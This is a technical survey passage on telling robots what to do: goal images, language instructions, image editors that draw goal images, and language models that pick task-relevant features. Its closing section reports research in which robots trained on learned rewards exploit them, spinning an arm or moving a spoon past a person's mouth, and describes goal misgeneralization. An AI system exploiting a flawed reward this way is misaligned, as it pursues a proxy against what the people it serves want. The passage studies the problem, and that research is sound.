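Words helped where the picture was ambiguous. Given only a goal image, the policy succeeded in 39% of the block tasks, and adding the instruction raised that to 81%. But adding words reduced success with new colours from 45% to 11%. The policy had apparently come to depend on the instruction, and it had never learned the word "purple".

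Foresight training more than made up for that loss. It requires the policy to predict what the scene will look like as it acts, and penalizes any difference between its prediction for the end of the task and the goal image. Liu and colleagues think this teaches the policy to connect its actions with their consequences. A simpler possible explanation is that having to reproduce the content of the goal image, which is one of the policy's inputs, just keeps the policy from ignoring it.

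On a real arm, the gains were smaller. Over four sets of tasks, the words-only policy succeeded in 36 of 140 trials, the policy with both inputs in 45, and the one with foresight training in 53. *GR-MG* (2024) reports that a policy given both text and a goal image did significantly better than versions with either input removed.

Other recent systems use a picture to identify an object and words to state what to do with it. *Interleave-VLA* (2025) lets a user replace a noun in a sentence with a cropped photo, an internet image or a sketch. It handled new objects and distractors much better than policies that took text alone. *DeicticVLA* (2026) accepts words, a gesture marking a region of the current view, or both, so the user doesn't have to describe one mug among several similar ones. *Guide, Think, Act* (2026) reports that a point or a box drawn on the image worked better than even a detailed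 description when the target was ambiguous. Points helped most when the target was among objects of the same kind, and boxes helped most with unfamiliar objects.

As with masks, the words then have to specify the mug's final position. OmniVLA, a navigation model described in *Less Is More* (2026), is more flexible because it accepts a goal image, an instruction, target coordinates or combinations of them.

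### When the words and the picture disagree

A user might send last week's photo of a blue mug with the instruction "put the white mug on the coaster". If mistakes in the photo and in the words are independent, the probability of a goal g is

P(g | photo, words) ∝ P(g) · P(photo | g) · P(words | g).

A user might ask for the white mug but supply a photo showing the blue one. If one user in five reuses a photo with the wrong mug in it, one in fifty names the wrong colour, and the robot considers both mugs equally likely beforehand, the white mug gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.196 and the blue one 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. The white mug is then about 12 times as likely, so the robot should use the sentence to choose the mug and the photo to decide where to put it.

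Training on pairs that always agree can't teach a policy these error rates or penalize it for relying on one input and ignoring the other. Yu and Mooney's tests contain a mild conflict. If the demonstration shows the red container at the front and the current scene has a green one there, the policy has to follow the instruction "put it in the front bin" rather than match the colour in the picture. Liu and colleagues met a sharper conflict when they used software to produce goal images from instructions. When the instruction called for a test tube in the second hole, the software sometimes showed it in the first or third. They give no success rates for those cases.

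There is more evidence about conflicts between an instruction and the scene in front of the robot, and it comes from vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and an instruction and output movements. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials over 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. The training and test scenes were so similar that a policy could usually infer the task from the image alone.

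*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) found the same on most of LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Removing the instructions lowered success by at most 11.2 percentage points, except in the part where one scene supports ten different goals. There, success fell from 95.8% to 9.2%, about what a policy would get by picking one of the ten goals at random.

A policy that can infer the task from the scene may ignore an instruction that contradicts it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) kept the starting scene fixed, gave the robot the instruction for a different task and checked which task it completed. One of the policies ignored the instruction when the layout predicted the task. In scenes that differed only in where the objects started, success was 61% to 64% even with unreadable instructions.

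The policies do process the words. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, replaced instructions with ones naming another object in the scene, with arbitrary nouns or with unrelated sentences. This changed the action predictions they read out from the network's middle layers, but the words had little influence on its final actions. A sentence paired with a goal image could also have little influence, since the image reveals even more about the task than the starting scene does.

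### What people leave out of instructions

Even a robot that follows instructions perfectly would have to fill in many details. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people videos of 15 tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. The researchers broke each task into steps, such as putting a banana in a bowl, and each step into an action, an object and a destination.

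The instructions covered 95% of these components for one-step tasks and 74% for tasks with three or more steps. The share of components that people named outright, instead of using a description such as "the bin on the left", also fell from 89% to 27%. The average instruction grew only from 9.1 to 15.8 words. People may spell out more for a robot than for another person, but the study didn't test this.

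Xu and Wu then measured how such omissions affected π0.5 on 120 simulated tasks. With complete instructions, it succeeded 38.0% of the time. The next table shows how much each change lowered that rate.

| Change to the instruction | Example | Loss in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Describe objects instead of naming them | "the bin on the left" | 2.8 |
| Give the result instead of the action | "The banana should be in the bowl" | 4.5 |
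| Leave out objects or destinations | "Put the mug and the cup away" | 11.1 |
| Give only the purpose | "I want the objects sorted by colour" | 15.2 |

A goal image could supply much of what is missing in the last two rows. A photo of the tidied room shows where the mug and the cup belong, and a photo of sorted objects shows which colour goes in which bin. A goal image wouldn't help when people merge several steps into one phrase. Each merged step lowered performance by 4.4 to 5.2 points across the three policies Xu and Wu tested, about as much as a missing object or destination. None of their tests included a goal image.

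He and Myers argue that describing a task is usually easier than providing a goal image, because the user would have to do the task first to photograph the result. *ImageInThat* (2025) avoids that step by letting users edit an image directly. In its user studies on four kitchen tasks, people gave instructions with less effort by editing images than by typing.

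## Can the robot make its own goal image from an instruction?

In *ImageInThat*, the user edits the image, but an image-editing model can make the edit from a sentence. The robot photographs the kitchen, the user asks for the mug to be put on the coaster, and the model edits the photo to show the mug there. A goal-conditioned policy then takes the edited photo as its goal image.

This goal image is an edited copy of the robot's own camera view, so if the edit is perfect, it differs from the scene only in the mug's position. If the lamp is off in the kitchen, it is also off in the image, so turning it on no longer brings the robot closer to its goal.

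The edited picture still specifies every visible feature, but it changes only the mug's place and keeps the rest of the kitchen as it is. A robot that matches the whole picture therefore leaves the lamp and the bowl alone. In effect, the method assumes that whatever the instruction doesn't mention should stay the same. That suits Ana, who cares only about the mug. Ben wants the lamp on but forgot to say so, so his goal image shows it off, whereas his own photo would have shown it on.

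### From imagined goals to edited photos

*Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (Kanu, Dessalene and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system that produced goals without editing a photo. An autoencoder compressed a simulated robot's camera image into six numbers, and one policy learned to reach the state described by any such set of numbers. A second policy took the current six numbers and an instruction, such as "move green puck north of blue puck", and produced six numbers for a goal state. It learned by trial and error, with a reward based on the true distance between each object and its destination. With two pucks on the table, the system succeeded in 32% of trials, compared with 9% for a policy that went directly from pixels and words to actions. It had a vocabulary of 12 words and no information about objects outside its own training.

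Image generators trained on web pictures bring much broader knowledge. In *Can Pre-Trained Text-to-Image Models Generate Visual Goals for Reinforcement Learning?*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2023) used one to edit a robot's starting views into 1,024 goal images per task, for tasks such as wiping a stain off a table. They then used the edited images as success examples for a classifier like VICE's.

Gao and colleagues found that existing image editors often changed parts of the picture that should have stayed the same: one frequently changed the colours of the whole image, and another altered the background. The group's system, LfVoid, first works out how the generator would redraw the original photo, then reuses the layout from that process when drawing the edited one. To move an object, it also needs a box marking the destination.

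SuSIE, the system that Black, Nakamoto and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models*, describe, gave the editor extra training on about 45,000 robot recordings and 75,000 clips of people handling objects. It works in a loop:

1. The editor takes the current camera view and the instruction, and draws the scene as it should look a short time later.
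2. A goal-conditioned policy, which never receives the instruction, moves towards that picture for a fixed number of steps.
3. The editor draws a new picture from the new camera view, and the loop repeats until time runs out.

As usual, the policy trains on goal images taken from the same recordings as its actions. This does little harm here because the images SuSIE generates also match the scene in lighting and background.

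On a real arm, SuSIE's average success rates in three scenes were 87%, 50% and 88%. A policy with the same architecture that was given the goal only in words averaged 63%, 20% and 18%. Black and colleagues also gave a similar policy a real photo of the finished task, and it averaged 83%, 5% and 78%. Most of SuSIE's lead over the photo-guided policy came from the second scene, where the robot had to grasp a smooth plastic pepper almost as wide as its gripper. SuSIE's intermediate pictures helped by showing where the gripper should go, not by expressing the goal more clearly.

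### GIFT: one picture for the whole task

*GIFT* generates an image of the finished task once, at the start, and uses it throughout. It makes the image with an open image model fine-tuned on the first and last frames of robot recordings. The prompt describes two pictures side by side, with the robot's current view on the left and the same scene after the task on the right. The model refines both halves together over 20 steps. During the first five, the system blends the internal features of the two halves equally, which keeps their layouts aligned. Without the blending, less important objects sometimes faded and the brightness of the scene changed.

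Most large pretrained robot policies have no input for a goal image, so the system has to add one without disturbing what the policy already knows. An image encoder turns the current view and the goal image into features F_t and F_g. The policy then receives

E_t = Z(P_g(F_g − F_t)) + P_o(F_t)

where P_g and P_o convert the features into the policy's format, and Z is a layer whose weights start at zero. At first Z outputs nothing, so the policy behaves as before, and training gradually gives the goal image more influence. The subtraction cancels whatever already matches the goal, much as in *Goal-Aware Prediction*. On one set of simulated tasks, the original policy succeeded 51.3% of the time. Adding the goal image raised this to 57.5% without the subtraction and 67.7% with it.

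On a second set of simulated tasks, with altered backgrounds, lighting, textures and distractors, the average success rate rose from 61.3% to 74.7%. About two thirds of that gain came from one of the four tasks, opening and closing drawers. A weaker policy never managed to put an apple in a drawer, with or without a goal image.

*GIFT* reports success rates for a real robot in dim light, with 30 trials per condition. With the goal image added, success rose from 33.3% to 51.7% at picking up objects and from 23.3% to 36.7% at putting them in a basket. In normal light, the rates rose from 56.7% to 71.7% and from 36.7% to 43.3%. Success was lower in dim light even though the editor worked from the dim view, so a mismatch with the goal image can't be the only reason that policies struggle when the light changes. With only 30 trials, gains of this size could easily be due to chance. Two of the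 rates, 51.7% and 71.7%, also don't match any whole number of successes out of 30.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers kept the policy fixed and changed the source of the goal image. The next table shows success rates on four sets of simulated household tasks. The "no goal image" column is for the policy before they added the goal input.

| Task set | No goal image | Degraded images | SuSIE's editor | Fast version of the editor | Full editor | Real final image |
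|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 84.7% | 50.4% | 48.6% | 85.6% | 89.5% | 89.9% |
| Object | 88.4% | 58.4% | 60.5% | 85.9% | 90.6% | 92.1% |
| Goal | 79.2% | 55.1% | 58.1% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 88.1% |
| Long | 53.7% | 24.0% | 20.9% | 55.7% | 56.0% | 56.5% |

Compared with no goal image, a bad one lowered success by 21 to 36 points, while a perfect one raised it by only 3 to 9. Success with the full editor's images was within two points of success with the real image on every set. The comparison puts SuSIE at a disadvantage because its editor learned to draw the near future, not the end of a task.

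When the researchers removed the instruction and kept the goal image, success at grasping and stacking fell to zero. Generating the image takes about 4.2 seconds, which made whole runs 23% to 64% longer, depending on the policy.

### SGE-Goal: first where, then what

SGE-Goal, the system in *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, determines where the change should happen before it draws the goal image. Pretrained detectors find the object named in the instruction and create a mask of its pixels in the current view. An image model then predicts a second mask, showing where the object will be afterwards. Another image model draws the goal image from the current view, the instruction and both masks.

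While that last model trains, it incurs an extra penalty for any change outside the masks:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ [(xᵢ − oᵢ)(1 − mᵢ)]²

Here xᵢ is pixel i of the edited image, oᵢ is the same pixel in the current view, and N is the number of pixel values. The mask value mᵢ is 1 if the pixel lies in either mask and 0 otherwise. The penalty builds into training the assumption that everything outside the masks should stay the same.

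The training masks come from robot videos. Software tracks each object, measures how far it moved, and marks the ones that moved as relevant. It sometimes makes mistakes, such as missing a tap that turned on the spot and marking a hob grate that had never moved.

The researchers tested the images in a simulated room with a desk, drawers and blocks, using GR-MG, an existing policy that takes both a goal image and an instruction. In the longer test, the robot had to complete five tasks in a row.

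| Source of the goal image | One task | Five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Real final image | 73.6% | not tested |
| SGE-Goal | 73.1% | 30.9% |
| SGE-Goal without the second mask | 60.1% | 3.5% |
| SGE-Goal without either mask | 50.7% | 1.1% |
| The same editor without extra training | 50.3% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 63.3% | 4.4% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 60.2% | 3.4% |
| SuSIE's editor | 55.8% | 1.0% |
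| None (instruction only) | 59.0% | 0.2% |

Most of SGE-Goal's advantage comes from the second mask, which shows where the object should end up. On single tasks, poor images again gave worse results than no image.

When the robot does five tasks in a row, each goal image is an edit of the previous one, so mistakes can build up. If the tasks were independent, a 63.3% success rate on each would mean completing all five 10% of the time, but with Gemini's images the actual rate was 4.4%. With SGE-Goal's images, a 73.1% success rate on each would mean completing all five 21% of the time, but the actual rate was 30.9%. This fits the researchers' explanation that other editors make small unwanted changes at every step.

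SGE-Goal did not do best on every test. On simulated copies of four real-robot tasks, the robot succeeded in 12 of 96 trials with Gemini's images, 10 with those from the better SGE-Goal version, and 7 (7.3%) with SuSIE's. There is no real difference between the Gemini and SGE-Goal results. *GIFT* reports 31.9% for the whole SuSIE system on the same four tasks. That figure is probably higher partly because the whole system keeps redrawing its goal image, while the 7.3% test used one image per task.

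### Which mistakes in the picture matter

SGE-Goal also scored images from nine editors on 15 properties and measured how closely each property's ranking of the editors matched their ranking by robot success. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is identical. With GR-MG's success, the correlation was 0.92 for choosing the right object and 0.90 for reaching the right final state, but only 0.25 for realism. Qwen Image Edit made the most realistic images but ranked sixth of the nine editors in GR-MG's success.

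For objects that the editor invented or removed, the correlation was below 0.1. Black and colleagues similarly observed that their policy coped fairly well when the editor added things to the background, apparently because the policy attended mainly to the gripper and the target. But unwanted colour changes had a correlation of 0.78. Because the nine editors differ in many ways at once, comparing them can't show which of these errors causes failures. A direct test would alter only the sugar bowl or the light in correct goal images.

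Giving a policy the instruction as well as the goal image can make the editor's mistakes harder to see. The researchers trained a third policy that could use a goal image, an instruction or both. With only the goal image, its success rate ranged from 15.6% to 35.6% depending on the editor. With both, it ranged from 45.3% to 49.3%, since the policy mostly didn't need the image.

The failures that the SGE-Goal team show include several that would matter in a kitchen:

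- **Wrong object.** The instruction concerned a yellow duck hidden in a box, and the system marked a yellow pepper instead. Near-identical objects cause the same confusion.
- **Wrong place.** The system put a fork on a pot when the instruction asked for it to the left of the pot.
- **Invented object.** After the robot grasped a blue block, a magenta one appeared where it had been.
- **Impossible state.** A cloth appeared as a see-through double image, in its old shape and its new one at once.

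A physics simulator can reject some of the impossible states, such as objects that float or pass through each other. *IM-ENGINE* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) edits pictures of simulated scenes so that, for example, a mug hangs on a mug tree. It estimates the mug's position in three dimensions from the edited picture, using the unmoved tree to fix the scale. The simulator then tries nearby positions and keeps only those where the mug doesn't overlap anything and stays put under gravity. This check requires an exact model of every object, which a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen wouldn't have, so *IM-ENGINE* uses it to produce training data. The check would also accept a mug resting stably on the wrong coaster.

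### The editor's choice or the user's

Gao and colleagues argue that images usually convey more detail than language, with less ambiguity. This is true of a photo the user took, but when a model generates the image, the model supplies the extra detail.

The editor receives only the instruction and the current view, so nothing the user left unsaid can affect the picture. If Ana and Ben send the same words, the picture can't distinguish their goals, just as the robot's own random movements can't. The picture can still help, because the editor can draw a mug on a coaster and the policy may follow pictures better than words. That is probably why GR-MG did better with SGE-Goal's images than with instructions alone.

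Suppose there are two coasters on the table and the user asks the robot to put the mug "on the coaster", meaning the left one. The instruction fits both. If most of the image editor's training videos showed objects moving to the right, it might draw the mug on the right coaster nine times out of ten. The policy then gets an exact target, with no sign that the instruction was ambiguous. If the user would accept either coaster, the editor's choice does no harm, except that the robot may keep trying for the right one when the left is easier to reach.

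*GIFT* generated goal images with three random seeds and found that the success rate had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. This consistency doesn't show that the editor chose correctly, because an editor that always chose the right-hand coaster would also be consistent, even when the instruction meant another one.

LfVoid generates a set of goal images instead of one. But the size principle doesn't apply to them, because they are sampled from what the image editor tends to produce, not from the user's goal set. If all 1,024 images show the right coaster, the robot has learned about the editor. LfVoid's box does carry information about the user if the user draws it.

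Neither system's tests measure this problem. Typical instructions, such as "put the carrot on the plate" and "stack the green block on the yellow block", name the object and the destination, and any result that fits the words counts as a success. Real instructions are often vaguer. Given "I want the objects sorted by colour", one of Xu and Wu's examples, the editor would have to make up which colour goes in which bin.

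## Can a language model say which features matter?

When an image editor fills in what the user left unsaid, its guesses are mixed in with everything else in the picture. A language model, a network trained to predict text, can output its guesses as a list of features, which a person can read and correct. For "put a clean mug on the coaster", the list will probably include the mug, the coaster and the inside of the mug, and leave out the lamp, the bowl and the evening light. That list picks out one of the 48 goal sets.

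The language model acts as a prior over the possible subsets S, favouring those that people usually care about. The robot masks out features outside the chosen subset before learning, so it should need fewer demonstrations, because there are fewer features it could wrongly treat as relevant.

### From a sentence to a masked picture

Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, call their method LGA. It has five steps:

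1. The user describes the task in words, such as "Bring me the fruit".
2. Software turns the robot's camera image into a text list of the objects in view.
3. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, picks the features that matter for the task.
4. An image editor turns the picture into a mask of those objects.
5. A policy learns from a small number of demonstrations to turn masked pictures into actions.

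The policy π receives the masked picture but not the instruction. Training minimizes the average of ‖π(f(s, ℓ)) − a‖², where f(s, ℓ) is the masked picture for state s and instruction ℓ, and a is the recorded action.

In the simulated tests, each object had one of 29 types and one of 81 colours or textures. For each type and each texture separately, the system asked GPT-4 whether the target object could have it, which took 110 yes-or-no questions per instruction. The answers form two separate lists, so the system accepts every combination of an accepted type and an accepted texture. These lists can't express the goal of a user who would take a red apple or a green pear but not a green apple.

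### Comparison with lists that people wrote

Peng and colleagues had 18 people choose the relevant features by hand from the full list. In another condition, people corrected lists that GPT-4 had filled in. The 13 tasks included fetching "something to drink water out of" and sweeping a block without touching a pan.

Policies trained with GPT-4's feature lists, corrected versions of them or handwritten lists all beat policies that learned from the whole image and the instruction. The advantage held at every number of demonstrations from 10 to 50, though Peng and colleagues don't report how many demonstrations the lists saved. GPT-4's lists led to about the same success as the handwritten ones and took significantly less of people's time, even when people corrected them.

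Three of the researchers decided which features counted as relevant, and some of their decisions are debatable. They counted a pan as something to drink water out of. For "Bring me the red heart", they accepted a "dark red swirl" texture but left out "red swirl", while GPT-4 accepted both. Still, most people would give similar answers for these tasks, so the tasks favour a method that relies on common opinion.

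LGA also outperformed ordinary imitation when the colours changed or a distractor appeared. It was also better in a test where the policy was trained on scenes with either a tomato or an apple, then tested on scenes with both, sometimes with a new instruction to bring "a fruit".

Peng and colleagues then gave a four-legged Spot robot one demonstration each of bringing fruit and throwing away a drink. They report that it did both tasks consistently when they changed the target object, such as from a soda can to a water bottle, and added distractors. Most failures happened when software misdescribed an object. This problem could not appear in the earlier tests because the simulator had supplied perfect object names and outlines.

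### The same words, followed by different behaviour

LGA can select only the features that the instruction and general knowledge suggest. Suppose someone asks a robot to throw away a can and shows it how. They walk straight over a shirt on the floor in one demonstration but go around a drill in another. The instruction is the same both times, and LGA masks out both the shirt and the drill.

PLGA, the method in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), infers unstated preferences from pairs of demonstrations in which the movements differ but LGA's masked pictures are the same. GPT-4 receives the features that the two scenes share and the features that differ, and returns possible preferences, such as "avoid electronics", with a probability for each. The system takes the most probable preference, or asks the user if the probabilities are too spread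 out. GPT-4 then chooses the relevant features again with that preference stated.

After demonstrations with the drill and the shirt, the Spot robot avoided a laptop and walked across a pair of trousers. In simulation, Peng and colleagues tested PLGA on nine preferences, with 20 demonstrations per preference from a program that acted as the user. PLGA tended to do better than LGA, but the difference was significant for only four tasks, and they tested each policy on only five scenes. They don't report how many demonstrations PLGA saves.

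Most people share the nine preferences, such as picking ripe tomatoes and avoiding a hot stove. A second test used the personal preferences of 12 people, such as a favourite food. In that test, a version of PLGA that relied on GPT-4's best guess did worse than one that could ask people about their preferences.

### Finding a feature by comparing two paths

In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), the robot learns a reward instead of a policy. The method, ALGAE, gives the language model GPT-4o a person's demonstration and the path the robot would take under its current reward. GPT-4o names one feature that explains the difference and writes code to compute that feature. Inverse reinforcement learning then sets each feature's weight in the reward, and the cycle repeats until the robot's path is close to the demonstration.

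The next table shows results for a simulated arm carrying a cup of coffee, after the researchers moved the object the user cared about. A score of 1 means the best available path under the user's true reward, and 0 means the worst.

| What the user cares about | ALGAE | GPT-4o names all features at once | GPT-4o names features and weights | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not passing over the laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
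| Staying close to the table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Keeping the cup upright | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Distance from the person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

Comparing paths helped a great deal with the laptop but hardly at all with the person. Without the comparison, GPT-4o tended to name many irrelevant features. For example, on a Spot robot in a cluttered room, it included the robot's position relative to every object. ALGAE used three demonstrations per task on that robot, but the paper doesn't measure how many more another method would need. In simulation, the researchers used the true features to decide when a path was close enough, which a real robot could not do.

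### Masks as a penalty

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines a reward learned from demonstrations with masks from a language model. A robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. The state consists of 19 numbers giving the gripper's position and orientation, the positions of the person and the laptop, and the table's height. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o marks each number j as relevant (mⱼ = 1) or irrelevant (mⱼ = 0).

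One way to use these marks is to set every irrelevant number to zero. Hwang and colleagues instead keep all the numbers and penalize the reward for reacting to the irrelevant ones:

L_mask = Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

Here r(s | ℓ) is the reward for state s under instruction ℓ, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with random noise added to its jth number. If GPT-4o marks the person's position as irrelevant, moving the person should not change the reward. Training minimizes the usual loss for explaining the demonstrations plus this penalty, weighted by λ.

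In simulation, a user could want more of, want less of or ignore each of five features, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the user who ignores everything. Hwang and colleagues scored each learned reward by how often it picked the better of two paths. A model that received the instruction but no mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as the model with a mask. Setting irrelevant numbers to zero took up to a third more demonstrations than using the penalty.

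Zeroing worked well with true masks but poorly with GPT-4o's, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. This is probably because zeroing a relevant number by mistake removes information that the demonstrations can't restore, while a mistaken penalty only makes that information harder to use.

Hwang and colleagues also measured how accurate the masks were for six simple preferences, each about the distance to one object.

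| Instruction | Marked numbers that were relevant | Relevant numbers that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ("Stay away from the laptop") | 79% | 100% |
| Ambiguous ("Stay away") | 53% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |

Staying away from the laptop depends on six numbers, which give the positions of the gripper and the laptop. At these rates, GPT-4o would mark seven or eight numbers as relevant for the clear instruction and about ten for the ambiguous one. It mostly erred by marking too many, as in ALGAE's tests.

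For the last row, GPT-5 compared the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path bends around the laptop, "Stay away" probably refers to the laptop. GPT-5's clarified instruction was correct 76.4% of the time. Here the demonstration clarifies the words, which is the reverse of adding a sentence to clarify a photo.

Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences on a real robot arm. The researchers measured regret, the true reward lost by following the path the learned reward ranked highest. Compared with the model without masks, regret was 59.4% lower with true masks and 44.8% lower with GPT-4o's masks, so GPT-4o's errors removed about a quarter of the benefit.

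### How often do models choose wrongly?

A language model can cause more trouble by leaving out a relevant object than by including an irrelevant one. In *LENS* (Liao, Holladay and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o picks the objects that a robot has to consider in a cluttered scene. If the robot fails, the system describes the failure to GPT-4o and requests a new selection. In a simulated task of pushing a letter-shaped block among other blocks, the robot succeeded in 39 of 45 trials with this selection and 17 of 30 without it. A real arm succeeded within three rounds 80% of the time, but many of those successes came in the second or third round. Liao and colleagues suggest that the first selection can omit objects whose contact with the robot or the target matters.

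An object can affect how a robot does a task without being part of the goal, as a sugar bowl does when it stands in the arm's way. One version of LENS still includes objects left out of the goal in its collision checks, while another uses software to paint them out of the image.

In *RADAR* (2026), masks chosen by a vision-language model raised a robot's success rates on three tasks from 10%, 0% and 0% to 80%, 80% and 100%. But a mask can go out of date. In *HSC-VLA* (2026), a robot that had to collect several bowls succeeded 10% of the time with a mask fixed at the start and 72% with one updated as the objects moved.

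Even when the system has chosen the right object, it may not find it in the image. *CDE* (2025) compared masks from a pretrained vision system with the true masks on five tasks. On the knob task, the masks barely overlapped because the vision system marked the wrong region or found nothing.

None of these tests checks whether a model shown a goal photo can name the features the photographer had in mind. A related benchmark, described in *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), tests whether models can work out a person's goal from what a wearable device records around them, including video and sound. The best vision-language model chose the right goal from several options 84% of the time, compared with 93% for people. When models had to write the goal themselves, they produced a relevant one only 55% of the time. Newer models would probably do better. But people also got 7% of the multiple-choice questions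 wrong, so some goals may be hard for anyone to infer from the surroundings.

### A user with an unusual wish

Carla is blind and finds the sugar bowl by touch, so she needs it to the left of the mug. A friend photographs the mug on the coaster with the bowl on its left, and Carla sends the photo to her robot with the words "put a clean mug on the coaster". A language model asked which features of the photo matter would most likely leave out the bowl's position, because hardly anyone who asks for a mug cares which side the bowl is on. If someone has since moved the bowl to the right, a robot that follows the model's answer will put down the mug and leave the bowl where it is, while a robot that matches the whole photo would move the bowl back.

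Suppose one user in a hundred needs the bowl on the left. A robot that used this figure as its prior could still learn what Carla wants. If her photos are random draws from her goal set, each photo with the bowl on the left doubles the odds that she needs it there, so ten such photos raise the odds from 1:99 to about 10:1. A mask that deletes the bowl sets that probability to zero, and no number of photos can raise it. With the penalty in *Masked IRL*, the bowl's position stays in the state, so demonstrations could outweigh a wrong mask if λ is small enough.

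PLGA would probably miss Carla's wish too. Suppose she moves the bowl on Monday, when it is on the right, and leaves it alone on Tuesday, when it is already on the left. PLGA describes each scene to GPT-4 by its objects and their colours, which are the same on both days, so GPT-4 has no difference to explain. ALGAE uses positions, so it might find that the bowl's side matters. But for the Spot robot, its language model is prompted for a feature that makes sense for the goal, and it may not propose the bowl's side for a task about a mug. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the model's prior agrees with the behaviour the user wants.

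A better language model would estimate more accurately what most people want, which doesn't help Carla. The estimate may not even be right for most people. Peng and colleagues note in the PLGA paper that internet text is biased and doesn't represent human preferences around the world. A preference that is common where the user lives can therefore be rare in the model's training text.

For high-stakes tasks and personal preferences, Peng and colleagues recommend the version of LGA in which people correct GPT-4's list. That version would work for Carla if the bowl's position is one of the features she can choose and she notices that GPT-4 left it out.

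## What if the robot's features are not the person's features?

A person can add a feature that a language model left out of its list of relevant features, but only if the robot can measure it. If the robot records only where each mug stands, the person can't add "the mug is clean." The robot's features are then misspecified, meaning that they leave out something the person cares about.

Many systems learn a reward that is a weighted sum of features,

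r(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θ_dφ_d(s),

where φⱼ(s) is the value of feature j in state s and θⱼ is its weight. The learner chooses the weights that best explain the person's ratings, corrections or demonstrations. If a feature is missing, the learner explains them with the features it has.

### Near the sink instead of clean

Suppose the robot has to fetch a mug and put it on the coaster. The user rates the result 1 if the mug is clean and 0 if it is dirty. The only feature on the robot's list that differs between mugs is n, which is 1 if the mug stood near the sink and 0 otherwise. Clean mugs usually stand on the drying rack beside the sink. Of the first 20 mugs, ten came from near the sink, and nine of those were clean. Of the ten from elsewhere, one was clean.

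The best fit to these ratings is r = 0.1 + 0.8n. The user doesn't care where a mug comes from, but the robot has given "near the sink" a weight of 0.8. More ratings from the same kitchen would only make the robot more confident in that weight.

In general, the learned weight of a listed feature is its true weight plus b times the missing feature's true weight, where b is how much the missing feature rises when the listed one rises by 1. Here b is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the user slightly dislikes mugs from the rack because they drip, with a true weight of −0.2, the robot learns −0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.6, which has the wrong sign.

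The learned reward sorts 18 of the 20 mugs correctly. But after a dinner party, when the dirty mugs are in the sink and the clean ones are in the cupboard, the robot brings a dirty mug every time. If the robot measured each mug's distance to the sink instead of just classifying it as near or far, it would give its highest reward to a mug in the sink.

### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

Rewards learned by neural networks can fail in the same way. In preference learning, a person compares two recorded movements, A and B, and picks the better one. The network learns a reward r under which the person prefers B with probability e^{r(B)} / (e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}).

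Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained such networks on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks. A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons. One robot then learned by trial and error to maximize the learned reward, and a second robot learned the same way to maximize the true reward.

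| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly every recorded movement approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance from spoon to mouth predicted the preferences about as well as the actual distance. But the signed distance keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, fast movement happened to correlate slightly with high reward, so the robot folded its arm and spun. Researchers call it causal confusion when a model relies on something that only correlates with what matters.

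The trial-and-error training had worked as intended. In all three tasks, the misbehaving robot collected more of the learned reward than the robot that did the task properly. It did so by reaching states that the recorded movements hardly covered. The test comparisons came from the same kind of recordings, so they couldn't reveal the problem.

One test closely matches the missing "clean" feature. The preferences depended on whether the food reached the person's mouth, but Tien and colleagues hid the food from the network that learned the reward. The robot succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the network had all the relevant features. It brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot with the same restricted view succeeded 99.0% of the time when given the true reward, so it could feed a person without seeing the food as long as its reward took the food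 into account.

Removing irrelevant features from the input helped a great deal in the reaching task but not in feeding, where the network had misused a relevant feature. For scratching, Tien and colleagues supplied more data, a larger network, error-free preferences and every feature the true reward depends on. They also removed the irrelevant features, but the robot still failed. Performance rose sharply only when they added a feature that directly recorded whether the robot had just scratched the itch. The network already had the inputs needed to compute that feature but didn't combine them correctly.

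*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls causal confusion in reward learning "reward confusion." It notes that causal confusion can also make an agent pursue the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. For example, in a video game where the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

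### Noticing that no weights fit

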